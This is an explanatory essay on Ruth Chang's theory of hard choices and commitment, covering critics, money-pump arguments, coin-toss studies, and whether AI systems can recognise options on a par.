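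Some of Chang's remarks suggest that withdrawing is not always so easy. She describes someone committed to a partner, Elba, who after a year of quarrels is *unable* to keep willing Elba's needs to be reasons. If people can lose the power to sustain a commitment, presumably they can sometimes lack the power to end one too. When Jaakko Reinikainen, another participant in the discussion, asked how willing differs from wanting, Chang answered that people control their willing but not their desires. If they cannot always control their willing, the two are more alike than her answer suggests.

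### Committing as holding oneself to account

Schaab keeps the idea that people can create reasons by an act of will, but he explains the act differently, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Suppose Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. One reason for him to move is that he is making Bella worse off. Another is that Bella can legitimately demand that he move. Darwall calls reasons of this second kind *second-personal*, because they depend on one person's authority to hold another to account. Bella's demand gives Arnold a new reason rather than pointing out one he already had, and that reason would not exist if she had no authority to make the demand.

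Committing has a similar structure. Jane wills there to be a reason that exists because she wills it, much as Bella gives Arnold a reason that exists because she has the authority to give it. But Bella's demand needs someone to receive it, and only Jane could receive Jane's. On Schaab's account, Jane commits to painting by demanding it of herself, and she also has to accept the demand, much as a person accepts a promise. This puts her under a *pro tanto* obligation to herself, meaning one that has some weight but that other considerations can outweigh.

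Schaab can now separate breaking a commitment from ending it. Arnold ignoring Bella's demand is different from Bella waiving it. Similarly, Jane may break her commitment by taking the bank job while still holding herself to painting, or end it by releasing herself first. Schaab finds some support for this in the guilt and self-reproach people feel when they break their commitments, since a person who reproaches herself is both the accuser and the accused.

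Schaab also borrows an argument from Alida Liberman and Mark Schroeder, who compare commitments with obligations and with reasons that merely recommend something. People can ignore recommending reasons without having anything to answer for. Someone might have reason to take a walk, take a nap and call their mother, but they can't do all three at once. But someone who breaks a commitment is open to criticism, even if something more important came up. It also makes sense to ask what fact a reason consists in, whereas an obligation does not seem to consist in a fact. And people can owe an obligation to somebody. Schaab admits that this is less obvious for private commitments than for promises, but sees no reason to deny it.

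If commitments are obligations, Chang has misdescribed what Jane does. Jane commits to painting itself, and its novelty may help to justify that commitment, but she does not turn the novelty into a reason.

Schaab can also answer the example of the cruel Jane. Following Darwall, he holds that a demand creates a reason only if it is justifiable to everyone as an equal. Someone who tries to commit to enslaving another person creates no reason, because an enslaver refuses to recognise the victim's standing to make demands. Schaab expects the same requirement to rule out Jane's appeal to the disappointment of the poor, though he does not work out what else it rules out. The requirement still allows a person to acquire an obligation to do something that is wrong in the circumstances, but stronger moral considerations will outweigh that obligation.

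Despite these advantages, Schaab's view faces the old objection that Jane can cancel a duty to herself whenever it becomes inconvenient, because she is also the person to whom she owes it. Schaab may reply that Jane can neglect the duty without cancelling it. But Chang can equally say that Jane can neglect a will-based reason without withdrawing it. If the reply succeeds, it works for both views, and it is not clear that accountability is needed to explain how Jane can fail to act on her commitment.

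Obligation also seems too strong a notion for some commitments. The teenager who commits to Prince Harry and drops him the same day has hardly let themselves down. People can also have obligations whether or not their other reasons have run out, so Jane's obligation to paint might still count, and perhaps prevail, even after the bank had made an offer that was clearly better for her. Chang's priority rule excludes that, and Schaab mostly sets the rule aside. Chang would also ask where Jane gets her authority over herself. If she has it as a member of a moral community, the account starts to look like one of the normative explanations that Chang thinks cannot make reasons "up to us".

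### An ordinary reason under another name?

Other critics can accept that something has changed for Jane but deny that explaining it requires a new kind of reason. The change may be that she now has a plan. People who keep reopening settled questions get little done, and someone who plans to paint while still negotiating with the bank is inconsistent. But Jane could remove the inconsistency either by dropping the plan or by carrying it out, so consistency gives her no more reason to paint than to go into banking.

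Schaab makes a similar point about belief. If committing involves Jane coming to believe that she ought to paint, rationality may then require her to intend to paint, but only because of a belief that had no good basis when she formed it. Deriving a reason from this would be the ordinary, illegitimate kind of bootstrapping. At most, rationality requires Jane either to form the intention or to give up the belief.

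These arguments show that neither a plan nor a belief gives Jane the created reason that Chang says she has. They don't answer a critic who thinks she has no such reason. Chang's case against Bratman's self-governing policies has the same limit, since people who reject created reasons don't expect adopting a policy to create any.

The later effects of committing cannot explain Jane's first morning, because there have not been any yet. A year on, when she has a studio and a gallery waiting for her pictures, they might explain nearly everything. Chang says of the costs of leaving a marriage that "Lawyers call it alimony." In cases like these, a will-based reason would be very hard to detect among the others, so it is risky to infer from the strength of long commitments that we have a power to create reasons.

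In *When Reasons Run Out*, which is about likes and dislikes, Kay offers a way to explain how a choice can be rational without any new reason. Suppose you choose vanilla ice cream over chocolate because vanilla appeals to you. Philosophers who think that reasons come from such attitudes can easily explain why this is rational by saying that the appeal gives you a reason. Philosophers who think that reasons depend on what the options are like, whatever anyone's attitude to them, need a different explanation. Kay proposes that when people cannot base a choice on a judgement about what they have most reason to do, *structural rationality* permits them to choose something just because they favour it. (Structural rationality concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, rather than how well they respond to reasons.) On this view, favouring something makes it rational to choose but is not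 a reason to choose it.

This idea extends easily from ice cream to careers. Jane cannot judge that she has most reason to choose painting, or most reason to choose banking. But she favours painting, perhaps more than ever after the night she committed to it, so she may rationally choose it. Her choice is less arbitrary than a coin toss, and it involves no new reason.

Chang, however, claims more than a permission. On a view like Kay's, Jane may paint, but she could also take the bank job without making a mistake about her reasons, and if she came to favour banking by lunchtime, she could rationally choose it. Suppose Jane, alone in her kitchen with nothing signed, rings the bank and accepts the job while she is still committed to painting. If her commitment has tipped the balance, Chang must say that she is failing to do what she has most reason to do. Those who see no such failure, or only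 a failure to keep to a plan, do not need will-based reasons to explain her case.

Tadros's symposium paper, *Appropriate Normative Powers*, concerns rights and duties more than reasons, and it is not a rebuttal of Chang. It rejects explanations of normative powers that appeal to their usefulness or to people's interest in having them. Tadros suggests instead that limiting someone's freedom can be an appropriate response to a decision. In discussion, he and Chang agreed about more than their papers suggest. Both think an act of will can by itself create a new duty or reason. Tadros adds that the new duty is an appropriate response to what the person has willed, and that it need not rest on a deeper value. Chang objects that this puts the duty in the same class as the reason not to walk over a grave, which has nothing to do with anyone's will. She concludes that his account cannot explain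 how reasons are up to us in a distinctive way. Tadros replies that a deeper explanation might explain that fact.

Tadros seems to be right that people do not lose control of something because there is an explanation of how they control it. He also doubts that normative powers always involve the special freedom that interests Chang. A patient who needs an operation to survive, and who has children to look after, may have a duty to consent to it, but the surgeon must not operate until she does. She has a power over what the surgeon may do, even if she is not morally free to withhold her consent. Tadros also wonders whether creating a reason requires a normative power. If two options are equally good and a person decides on one, the decision alone might give them a decisive reason to take it. He notes that others dispute this, and Chang is one of them.

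Jay Jian asks whether Chang's explanation is as different from its rivals as she thinks. On all of these views, Jane creates a reason partly because she wills it. The rival views add a principle that gives her willing this effect, while Chang adds that Jane's given reasons leave room for it, which is a normative fact too. Jian thinks a difference remains, since the principle is a source of the reason and the room is only a background condition, but asks whether Chang has a precise enough account of grounding to draw this distinction. Jian also points out that a general principle might let people create reasons in any choice, even if their given reasons then outweighed the new ones. On Chang's view, people can create reasons only when their given reasons leave room, so in that respect the rival view gives them more say over their reasons.

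### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have a rival explanation of why painting might seem to matter more to Jane in the morning, which is that choosing something can make people like it more. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Jack Brehm (1956) asked women students to rate several consumer products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. The chosen product tended to rise in their ratings and the rejected one to fall, especially when the two had started close together. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that this pattern can appear even if choosing doesn't change preferences. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who rates two products alike may really prefer one of them, which she will then tend both to choose and to rate higher the second time. When Chen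 and Risen had people give both ratings before choosing, the gap still widened in favour of what they later chose. To avoid this problem, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose between holiday destinations that they believed were flashing past too quickly to see. No destinations had appeared, so the choices could not reveal existing preferences, yet people afterwards gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled the studies that avoid the problem and found that choosing does change preferences.

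A changed rating does not show that anyone has created a reason. A rating measures how much a person likes an option, while a reason is a fact that counts in the option's favour. People can come to like an option more without having any more reason to take it. The subjects who chose blindly had not seen any fact about a destination that they could have willed to be a reason. If desires give people reasons, a new liking might give Jane one, but it would be a given reason, not a will-based one. This does not refute Chang, who never claimed that committing to something means liking it more, but it weakens one kind of evidence for her view. She says that the sign of a commitment is how facts seem to the person who has made it, but the novelty of painting might seem weightier to Jane in the morning even if she had only picked painting the night before, without committing to it.

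## Why not flip a coin?

Suppose Jane had tossed a coin that evening instead of committing to painting. It landed heads, so in the morning she turned the bank down. She ends up in the same career as if she had committed, and since her given reasons allowed either career, it is hard to say what she did wrong. If a toss is always good enough, nobody facing a hard choice needs to commit, even if Chang is right that commitments create reasons.

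### Chang's case against the coin

Chang holds in *Human in the Loop!* that it is never "intrinsically" permissible to settle a hard choice with a coin, meaning that the way the options compare never permits it. She does not object if Jane tosses a coin for some other reason, such as to save time.

She thinks Jane could toss a coin if any of the rival explanations of hard choices were right. Jane could do so if she knew so little about the careers that she was choosing between two black boxes. Her ignorance would have to be nearly total, since someone who thinks painting is probably better should paint. She could also toss a coin if the careers were incomparable or if "better career" were vague.

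Chang argues, in part, that each way options can compare has its own fitting response. According to *Hard Choices*, people should choose the better of two options and pick between equally good ones, but can only plump between incomparable ones. On this view, parity is a further relation, so it should have its own response too. But parity and equality might both permit picking.

Chang gives a fuller argument in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* Suppose it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald. If we decide to use "bald" so that it applies to him, nothing remains to settle about whether he is bald. But if Jane stipulates that painting is the better career, the question of how painting compares with banking is as open as before. Chang says a choice has *resolutional remainder* if the question of how the options compare stays open after someone has tried to close it by arbitrary stipulation.

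Some critics explain the remainder as a feeling. They suggest that people who stipulate an answer about their careers are uneasy because so much is at stake or because equally sensible people might stipulate the opposite. Chang replies with the example of a primary school teacher who has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, Timmy's or Tommy's. If the teacher just declares that Timmy's is more beautiful, little depends on it and she may never think about it again, but she has not settled how the paintings compare. In Chang's view, the paintings are on a par, so her declaration is false.

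This argument has some force against those who think hard choices are vague. They can reply that vagueness about what is good behaves differently from vagueness about hair, but then, as Chang says, they need to explain why. The argument is much weaker against tossing a coin, because Jane can toss one without stipulating anything about which career is better. She can think that neither is better and toss the coin for that reason. The shopper with two identical tins of soup is in the same position. If he declared the left-hand tin better, he would be wrong, and the tins would still be equally good. Yet Chang allows him to toss a coin. Resolutional remainder therefore cannot by itself make a toss impermissible.

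Chang could say instead that the toss leaves Jane with no more reason to paint than to go into banking. That is true, but it is also true of drifting, which Chang permits. A drifter still chooses an option for reasons that already counted in its favour, but so could Jane. She could toss her coin, get heads, and then paint because painting will let her do something new. It is hard to see why this should be forbidden if drifting is allowed.

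Chang has not always been so strict, either. In 2009 she gave the example of a diner torn between chicken pot pie and roasted squab, and said the diner should just pick. She might now say that dinner is not worth any more of the diner's time, but that would permit a coin toss in any minor hard choice.

Even on Chang's view, nobody has to commit. Committing is supposed to give Jane more reason to take one career and to let her help make her own rational identity. Tossing a coin does neither, but she does not act irrationally by choosing that way.

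### Raz on reasons and the will

In *Incommensurability and Agency*, Raz examines two conceptions of human action. On the rationalist conception, people typically do what they think the strongest reason supports. On the classical conception, which he prefers, reasons make some options *eligible* and the person then chooses among those, without needing a coin or a created reason. Jane's reasons rule out careers she would hate and leave banking and painting, and she chooses between those two by her will. She paints because painting will let her do something new. This is a good reason to paint, though no stronger than her reasons for banking, and Raz does not think it needs to be stronger.

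Bridges (2023), in *Beyond Rationalism*, reports that Raz used "the basic belief" for the view that reasons normally support several responses, none more than the others. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, reconstructs the argument for it. Only people's desires could plausibly rank nearly all their options, but Raz holds that desires do not give reasons, so reasons usually do not single out one option. Many philosophers would reject the claim about desires. Elson agrees that the classical conception would be plausible if options were so often incomparable, but he doubts that they are, because he thinks it is usually vague which option is best.

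In *Hard Choices*, Chang objects that Raz faces a dilemma. Suppose Jane wants to paint. If her wanting to paint already counted when she compared the careers, using it to settle the choice counts it twice, and she might as well count the bank's salary twice. If it did not count, using it now replaces her original choice with a different one, in which what she wants matters.

Raz can answer that he uses Jane's desire only to explain why she chose painting over the other eligible option, not to show that painting is better. She has a reason to paint and no stronger reason against it, and he thinks a rational choice requires nothing more. Chang denies that this is enough when options are incomparable. But if Jane's careers are on a par, Chang accepts that Jane can choose rationally between them for the reasons she already has. In that case, what Raz regards as normal human action is very close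 to what Chang calls drifting.

Raz's view and the coin both leave a puzzle about why people keep thinking about hard choices. Elson observes that house hunters who conclude that none of the remaining houses is best usually keep deliberating rather than roll a die. Chang took this persistence as a sign that people are working out what to commit to. Elson explains it by the ordinary benefits and drawbacks of thinking. He once found a travel insurance policy that seemed the best available, kept searching, and then bought it, surer by then that he was not wasting his money. He also imagines a prisoner who must wait an hour to escape and is certain that hitting the guard with a flowerpot will work better than locking him in the bathroom. The prisoner can sensibly keep deliberating, although Elson admits that some of this is planning rather than deliberation in the usual sense.

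His banana example is more convincing. A shopper can buy either of two bunches for £1. One is slightly riper and less bruised, and the other is bigger. Neither is better, and they need not be equally good, but comparing them with a notebook and a food scale would be a waste of time. So the fact that two options are on a par does not by itself make further thought worthwhile.

Chrisoula Andreou argues that a choice can be hard in the everyday sense even when one option is better, because the better option may lack something the other offers. A person might rightly go to a new friend's birthday party instead of a lecture on interstellar travel, and still miss something that no party provides. Jane's choice may be hard in the same way, since whichever career she takes, she gives up something it cannot replace. Andreou adds that people can sometimes overcome this difficulty by choosing well over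 time. Jane, for example, might work at the bank for five years and then paint. If Andreou is right, Jane's sense of loss does not show that her careers are on a par or that a coin toss would be a mistake.

### Losing £100 by permitted steps

The best argument against picking concerns a series of choices. Suppose an aunt has promised Jane £100 for brushes if she becomes a painter, so Jane starts with painting plus £100. She then receives two offers.

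1. She may swap painting plus £100 for banking. The two are on a par, so she tosses a coin, and it tells her to swap.
2. She may swap banking for painting without the £100. These are on a par too, so she tosses again, and again she swaps.

Jane is now a painter without the £100, although each step was permitted and she could have been a painter with it by refusing both offers. If she is next offered banking with £100 less, then painting with £100 less, and so on, each offer may be on a par with what she holds at the time. Each round of swaps would cost her another £100, so fifty rounds would cost her £5,000.

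This cannot happen to the shopper. If two tins are equally good, anything worse than the tin he gave up is also worse than the tin he is holding, so he will refuse it. He can therefore keep choosing by coin toss without loss. Jane's careers differ from the tins because, as the small-improvement test showed, they remain on a par after a small change to one of them. This is a reason to take more care when picking between options on a par.

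In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) analyses a version of this sequence that he credits to Chang. A *money pump* is a series of trades in which a person pays for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson writes about preferences rather than value. Someone has a *preferential gap* between an apple and an orange if they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. Like parity, a preferential gap remains after at least some small changes to the options. His main assumption is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. He also holds that whether people are rational should not depend on the situations they happen to meet, so it does not help Jane that nobody is likely to make her these offers.

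Some pumps are *forcing*, meaning that rationality requires the person to accept every trade. Jane's is not, because she may rationally refuse to swap at any step. Gustafsson's principle about luck rules out preferences that force a person to break a requirement of rationality. Jane's preferences don't force her to do that, so the pump alone does not show that she is irrational to find neither career better. It does show that "pick whenever neither option is better" is a bad policy for someone who applies it afresh each time.

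A commitment could protect Jane. When she takes the bank job, she might commit to the security it offers. If this gives her most reason to stay in banking, she will refuse the second offer, even if she has forgotten what she gave up. But she could later withdraw the commitment, commit to the novelty of painting instead, and lose the £100 after all.

A plan could also protect her if she knows that both offers are coming. She can stay with painting plus £100, swap once and become a banker, or swap twice and end up with painting alone. Since swapping twice is worse than not swapping, she rules it out. Then she tosses a coin to choose between the other two plans and follows the result.

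Or Jane could follow a rule against swapping what she has for anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down painting plus £100, so she may not take painting without the £100. This works even if the second offer is a surprise. As long as she never turns down something better than what she holds, the rule always permits her to keep what she holds, so she always has a permissible option. Andreou discusses a similar constraint and notes that it is weaker than Bratman's ban on "brute shuffling", which is settling on one option and then switching without a decisive reason. Under the weaker rule, Jane can still change careers whenever the swap does not defeat her own purposes.

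| Remedy | What Jane must remember | Does she create a reason? | Does it work if the second offer is a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nothing about earlier offers | Yes | Yes, while the commitment lasts |
| Plan made in advance | The plan | No | No |
| Rule about rejected options | What she turned down | No | Yes |

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) combines planning with a record of the past. It responds to a dispute about AI systems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design a system that lets people shut it down. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with such gaps will follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another it could have followed. Petersen proposes a rule to prevent this. The agent looks ahead to find the plans that are acceptable now, then chooses any of them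 that is not worse than a plan that was available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows what choices lie ahead avoids dominated plans, and he extends the result to many cases that involve chance.

Once Jane holds the bank job, staying and swapping it for painting both look acceptable. But when she began, swapping twice was a worse plan than keeping painting plus £100. The rule therefore excludes the second swap, and Jane stays at the bank.

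Someone might worry that Jane would then act as if she had preferred banking all along. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred that option, since it could equally well have set off the other way. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule still narrows the agent's options, only all at once at the start. Jane loses little by this, whatever it means for the design of AI systems, because she can begin by picking either career and the rule only prevents her from wasting £100.

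Jane can follow a plan or a rule without an act of will in Chang's sense. She only needs to remember her plan, or keep a list of what she has turned down, and stick to it. She does not have to make anything about banking a reason to be a banker. So the danger of losing money through repeated picking does not show that she has to commit.

### Changing direction at a cost

Chang calls this kind of loss *normative leakage* and does not think people always need to prevent it. In her example, someone chooses a career in interior design over one in banking, then swaps design for the same banking career without its year-end bonus. She holds that this can be perfectly rational. Broome, who thinks such cases are vague, holds that anyone who does this "necessarily does something wrong". However we make "better career" precise, we cannot rank design above banking, banking above banking without the bonus,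 and banking without the bonus above design, because that ranking is circular. Chang accepts that vagueness would rule out leakage, and she treats this as a reason against diagnosing such cases as vague.

Chang's defence of leakage begins with an imaginary Easy World, where people see at once which option is best or that two are equally good. Their reasons would determine every choice, including when to toss a coin. In her Challenging World, people have to work to discover what their reasons require, but those reasons still determine every choice. She thinks both worlds lack the room hard choices give us to decide for ourselves what to do. For her, this includes the freedom to change direction at some loss. The person who gives up design can commit to something about the banking job and thereby have most reason to take it, with or without the bonus.

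This describes many lives persuasively. If Jane left the bank after three years to paint, hardly anyone would call her irrational because an aunt had once offered her £100 to do it sooner. The rule about rejected options would have to allow for cases like this, in which she may have learned that banking is worse for her than she thought. But if she did learn that, ordinary reasons would explain why she left, and she would not need a special freedom to lose money.

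The defence is less persuasive if Jane hears about both offers at breakfast and has accepted both by lunch. She ends up with the career she started with and £100 less, and it is hard to see what freedom she would have lost by keeping the money. Chang could say that Jane made two real commitments and had most reason to do what she did each time. Gustafsson would still say that she knowingly paid for what she could have kept for free. They disagree about whether someone can act rationally at every step but irrationally over the whole series.

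Chang's defence also fits commitment better than drifting. Her principle allows someone to drift into banking and then drift back into painting, but that person loses the £100 without having exercised the power of self-determination that is supposed to make the loss worth permitting.

Chang adds that leakage has a limit, because people may swap only while the options are on a par. That limit would eventually stop Jane if only painting got worse, since banking would become the better career. But it would not stop her in the fifty rounds described earlier, in which both careers get worse together and each new offer is still on a par with the last. To avoid such losses, Jane needs a way to judge a series of choices as a whole, whether or not she ever commits.

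### An experiment with real coin tosses

The economist Steven Levitt used his website to recruit people who could not make up their minds and were willing to let a coin help them decide. *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, describes decisions ranging from whether to divorce to whether to change hair colour. Each person got a virtual coin toss, with one side meaning they should make the change and the other meaning they should leave things as they were.

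In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) studied people who tossed a coin to help them decide whether to make a change. Those who made a change later reported being substantially happier than those who did not, but people willing to change might have become happier anyway. Levitt therefore compared people by the result of the toss, which was random. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose toss came up for change were more likely to make one. They were also more satisfied with their decisions and happier six months later than people whose toss came up for keeping things as they were. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

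This is some comfort to anyone tempted to toss a coin, but it does not show how people fare when their options are on a par. Levitt recruited people who found it hard to decide, which can happen because they are ignorant, frightened or fond of routine. If changing tended to make people happier, many of them probably had an option that was better for their happiness and had not recognised it. Their options might still have been on a par overall, since happiness is not all that matters in a marriage or a career, but the study did not test whether they were. To find out, Levitt could have asked people who were thinking of leaving a job whether a small raise would settle the matter.

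The experiment also does not compare tossing a coin with committing. Both groups tossed a coin, and no one had to follow the result. Some people who left a job because of the toss may then have committed to the new job, and a happiness rating six months later would not distinguish them from people who had only followed the result.

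## Can an AI system recognise a hard choice and commit, or can it only pick?

Jane can settle her choice by tossing a coin, following a plan or committing to one of the careers. A computer program can easily produce a random number or follow a plan, but it is much less clear whether it could commit. It would also have to recognise which choices are hard, and Chang thinks current AI systems cannot do that. She grants that some of the most sophisticated designs allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but says that current design does not allow for hard choices.

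In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) separates two problems. The Identification Problem is that AI agents cannot tell hard choices from other choices. The Resolution Problem is that even an agent that could tell them apart would probably be unable to resolve a hard choice by deliberating, though it could still pick. Wang uses "AI agent" mainly for a system that makes the decision itself, such as software that steers a car, rather than one that gives advice. He also counts more choices as hard than Chang does, because he calls two options *incommensurable* whenever neither is better and they are not equal, which includes options that cannot be compared at all. His argument about recognition still applies to options on a par.

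### Scores and shortlists

The software that steers a self-driving car repeatedly chooses a path during a journey. According to Wang, it usually scores each option for safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the lane and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible view of how much danger is worth accepting to avoid delay.

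Software like this can never find two paths on a par, because either their totals are equal or one is better. If the totals are equal, the slightest improvement to one path breaks the tie, as it would between any two equally good options.

Another common method makes a shortlist by removing every option that another option beats on at least one measure and at least equals on the rest. The remaining options are called *Pareto optimal*. Wang's example is a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing out donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further gives sick patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but the longer journey increases the risk to the organ. The researchers could rule out some policies this way, and they left the choice among the others to policymakers.

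An option's place on the shortlist shows only that no rival is better in every respect. Suppose a traveller is choosing between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Both make the shortlist and may well be on a par. But as Wang points out, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both make it too, and nobody finds that choice hard. Two baskets of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges, would also both make it, even if the shopper values them exactly equally.

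Measures of a system's confidence do not help to identify hard choices either. A system that gives two options a probability of 50 per cent each is more "uncertain", in the technical sense, than one that gives them 10 and 90 per cent. But an even split can come from missing information or equally good options as well as from a hard choice.

Wang thinks this failure matters for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Experts might agree fully about which values matter and still hold that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is right. A system that needs an exact weighting then cannot do what they want. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and we would think something was wrong with the student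 if he had found the choice easy. Wang thinks the failure has become more serious because AI agents do more general work with less supervision. He does not object to the difference between people and machines in itself, since nobody has demanded that ordinary computer programs recognise hard choices.

### Several weightings at once

Wang's remedy borrows an idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when a person may permissibly prefer either. They compare such a person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang proposes that the agent imitate this jury by scoring the options several times, each time with slightly different weights. It treats one option as better only if that option scores higher under every weighting. If different weightings produce different rankings, it flags the choice as hard.

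Wang gives no figures, but invented ones show how the procedure works. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 for price and 9 for architecture. With a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on architecture, Lisbon's total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. The table gives the other totals and shows what happens as Lisbon gets cheaper and its price score rises.

| Lisbon's price score | Totals with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Totals with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Result |
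|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lisbon 6.8, Barcelona 6.6 | Lisbon 6.5, Barcelona 7.0 | Hard |
| 8.2 | Lisbon 6.92, Barcelona 6.6 | Lisbon 6.6, Barcelona 7.0 | Hard |
| 9.2 | Lisbon 7.52, Barcelona 6.6 | Lisbon 7.1, Barcelona 7.0 | Lisbon is better |

The small rise to 8.2 makes Lisbon better than it was on both weightings, but it doesn't make Lisbon better than Barcelona. So the procedure passes the small-improvement test, which no single weighting can do. A large enough improvement would still make Lisbon better than Barcelona, as it should.

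The procedure also answers a worry about learning from data that Laitinen and Sahlgren raise in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022). Because parity is not transitive, they expect that a system could learn it only from records of how each pair of options compares, and a hundred options form 4,950 pairs. With several weightings, the system needs only each option's own scores, and the failure of transitivity follows from the arithmetic. For example, Lisbon at 8 and Lisbon at 8.2 are both on a par with Barcelona, but Lisbon at 8.2 is better than Lisbon at 8.

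But the procedure doesn't settle how to assign the scores, and Laitinen and Sahlgren raise a difficulty with doing so. Equal differences in the facts often make unequal differences in value. A first car may transform someone's life, while a tenth hardly matters, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless as a machine. Likewise, a saving of €100 might decide whether one traveller can afford to go and mean nothing to another. Even a complete list of Lisbon's hotel prices is therefore not enough to establish that the city deserves an 8.

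Someone also has to choose the range of weights. Lisbon wins if price has more than four-sevenths of the weight (about 0.57), and Barcelona wins if it has less. The choice counts as hard only because 0.5 and 0.6 lie on either side of that figure. If the designer had allowed weights on price from 0.58 to 0.7, the agent would have ranked Lisbon first. Deciding which weights are permissible is a judgement about value, and in the case of the livers it would be controversial. The range also has exact limits, so Lisbon becomes the better city as soon as its price score passes 9, though nobody could claim to know the permissible weights that precisely. A range is still easier to defend than a single figure.

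The procedure also cannot show that the options are on a par in Chang's sense. Engineers use a similar technique, *robust optimisation*, when they assume that one weighting is correct but do not know which. Wang replies that his proposal assumes no correct weighting. But that is a difference in how the designer interprets the weightings, and the agent could flag the same choices either way. Someone who thinks that "better" is vague could also use these weightings, treating each as one way of making the word precise. The procedure can find choices that depend on how people weigh one value against another, but it cannot show why those choices are hard.

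In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, Chang calls for a fundamental and expensive redesign of AI models so that they can recognise parity. Systems that already score their options might need a smaller change, since they could repeat the calculation with different weights. Wang expects this to make them slower and more expensive, and leaves it to others to test whether it works.

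### Language models

A language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, seems to recognise hard choices easily. Someone who asks an advanced model about Jane's careers will probably get the answer that neither is clearly better, with a list of what counts in favour of each. Wang accepts this and criticises Chang for overlooking it, but he denies that the model has faced a hard choice. On his view, it plays the part of someone deciding. Enjoying Lisbon's seafood and saving money are not the model's own objectives, and it is hard to tell whether anything inside it amounts to weighing one consideration against another.

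The point about objectives fails because it would also apply to a human travel agent, who can weigh a client's love of food against the client's budget without expecting to eat the seafood. The point about what happens inside the model is stronger but not conclusive. It also makes little practical difference once software books the flights, because the traveller will go to Lisbon whether or not the software chose Lisbon by a decision theorist's standards.

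Wang also considers what follows if we treat language models as decision-makers, and finds no study in which a model identified options as incommensurable. Economists who test models for rationality, including Bini and colleagues in a 2026 working paper, assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so their methods could not detect anything else. Buyl and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where a model's principles conflict, but a shortlist already detects conflicts of principle. A principle of taking the most apples conflicts with a principle of taking the most oranges, whatever the two baskets are worth. Haas and colleagues, who published a plan for evaluating models' moral competence in *Nature* in 2026, want models to respond well to many considerations at once, which is different from knowing how the options compare. If Wang describes this work correctly, it does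 not show whether language models can recognise hard choices, because the researchers were not looking for that ability.

Wang thinks behaviour alone cannot distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. But he relies on the small-improvement test himself, and researchers could give that test to a language model. They could ask it many times, in varied wording, to choose between banking at £80,000 and painting, then between banking at £82,000 and painting, and then between the two salaries. If it always chose the higher salary but had no steady preference between painting and either bank job, that would be evidence that it was not treating the careers as equally good. It would not rule out ignorance or vagueness, but the same is true when people give those answers.

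Researchers might also train a model to predict which choices people find hard. Wang thinks this is possible in theory but not in practice, because people would have to label their own choices as incommensurable, and few can tell incommensurability apart from indifference or uncertainty. A small group of experts could, but they would not represent everyone else. It may be easier to ask people for the three ordinary comparisons in the small-improvement test and work out the label from their answers. The experiments by Messerli and Reuter suggest that people do make such judgements. Predicting what people find hard is not the same as deliberating, as Wang would object, but a system that only has to flag a hard choice may not need to deliberate about it.

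### Goodman's hard limits

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we can already know that no advance in technology will enable AI to resolve hard choices. Machine learning requires an *objective function*, a formula that turns results into a single number for training to raise or lower. Goodman argues that no such number can represent how options on a par compare. He directs this argument at Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who hoped to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else".

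Goodman draws the same conclusion about systems that learn people's values by watching their behaviour, an approach he associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet. A system that recognises only the three familiar relations will infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty, and predict that she would also choose pie with whipped cream over sorbet. But if the desserts are on a par, she may well take the sorbet next time. Wang makes a similar point about the traveller. A booking to Lisbon doesn't show whether the traveller preferred it all along, picked it, or found the choice hard and came to prefer Lisbon by deliberating.

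This is a good reason not to infer people's values from their choices. Goodman's argument from objective functions is weaker, because a number that guides training need not be one the trained system uses to compare options. For a language model trained to predict text, the number measures how well it predicts. If the text contains people saying that neither career is better, a model can score well by producing that answer. Natural selection is a rough parallel, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants but has produced people who face hard choices. Goodman was writing before ChatGPT, and his argument fits systems that rank options by expected reward much better than it fits language models.

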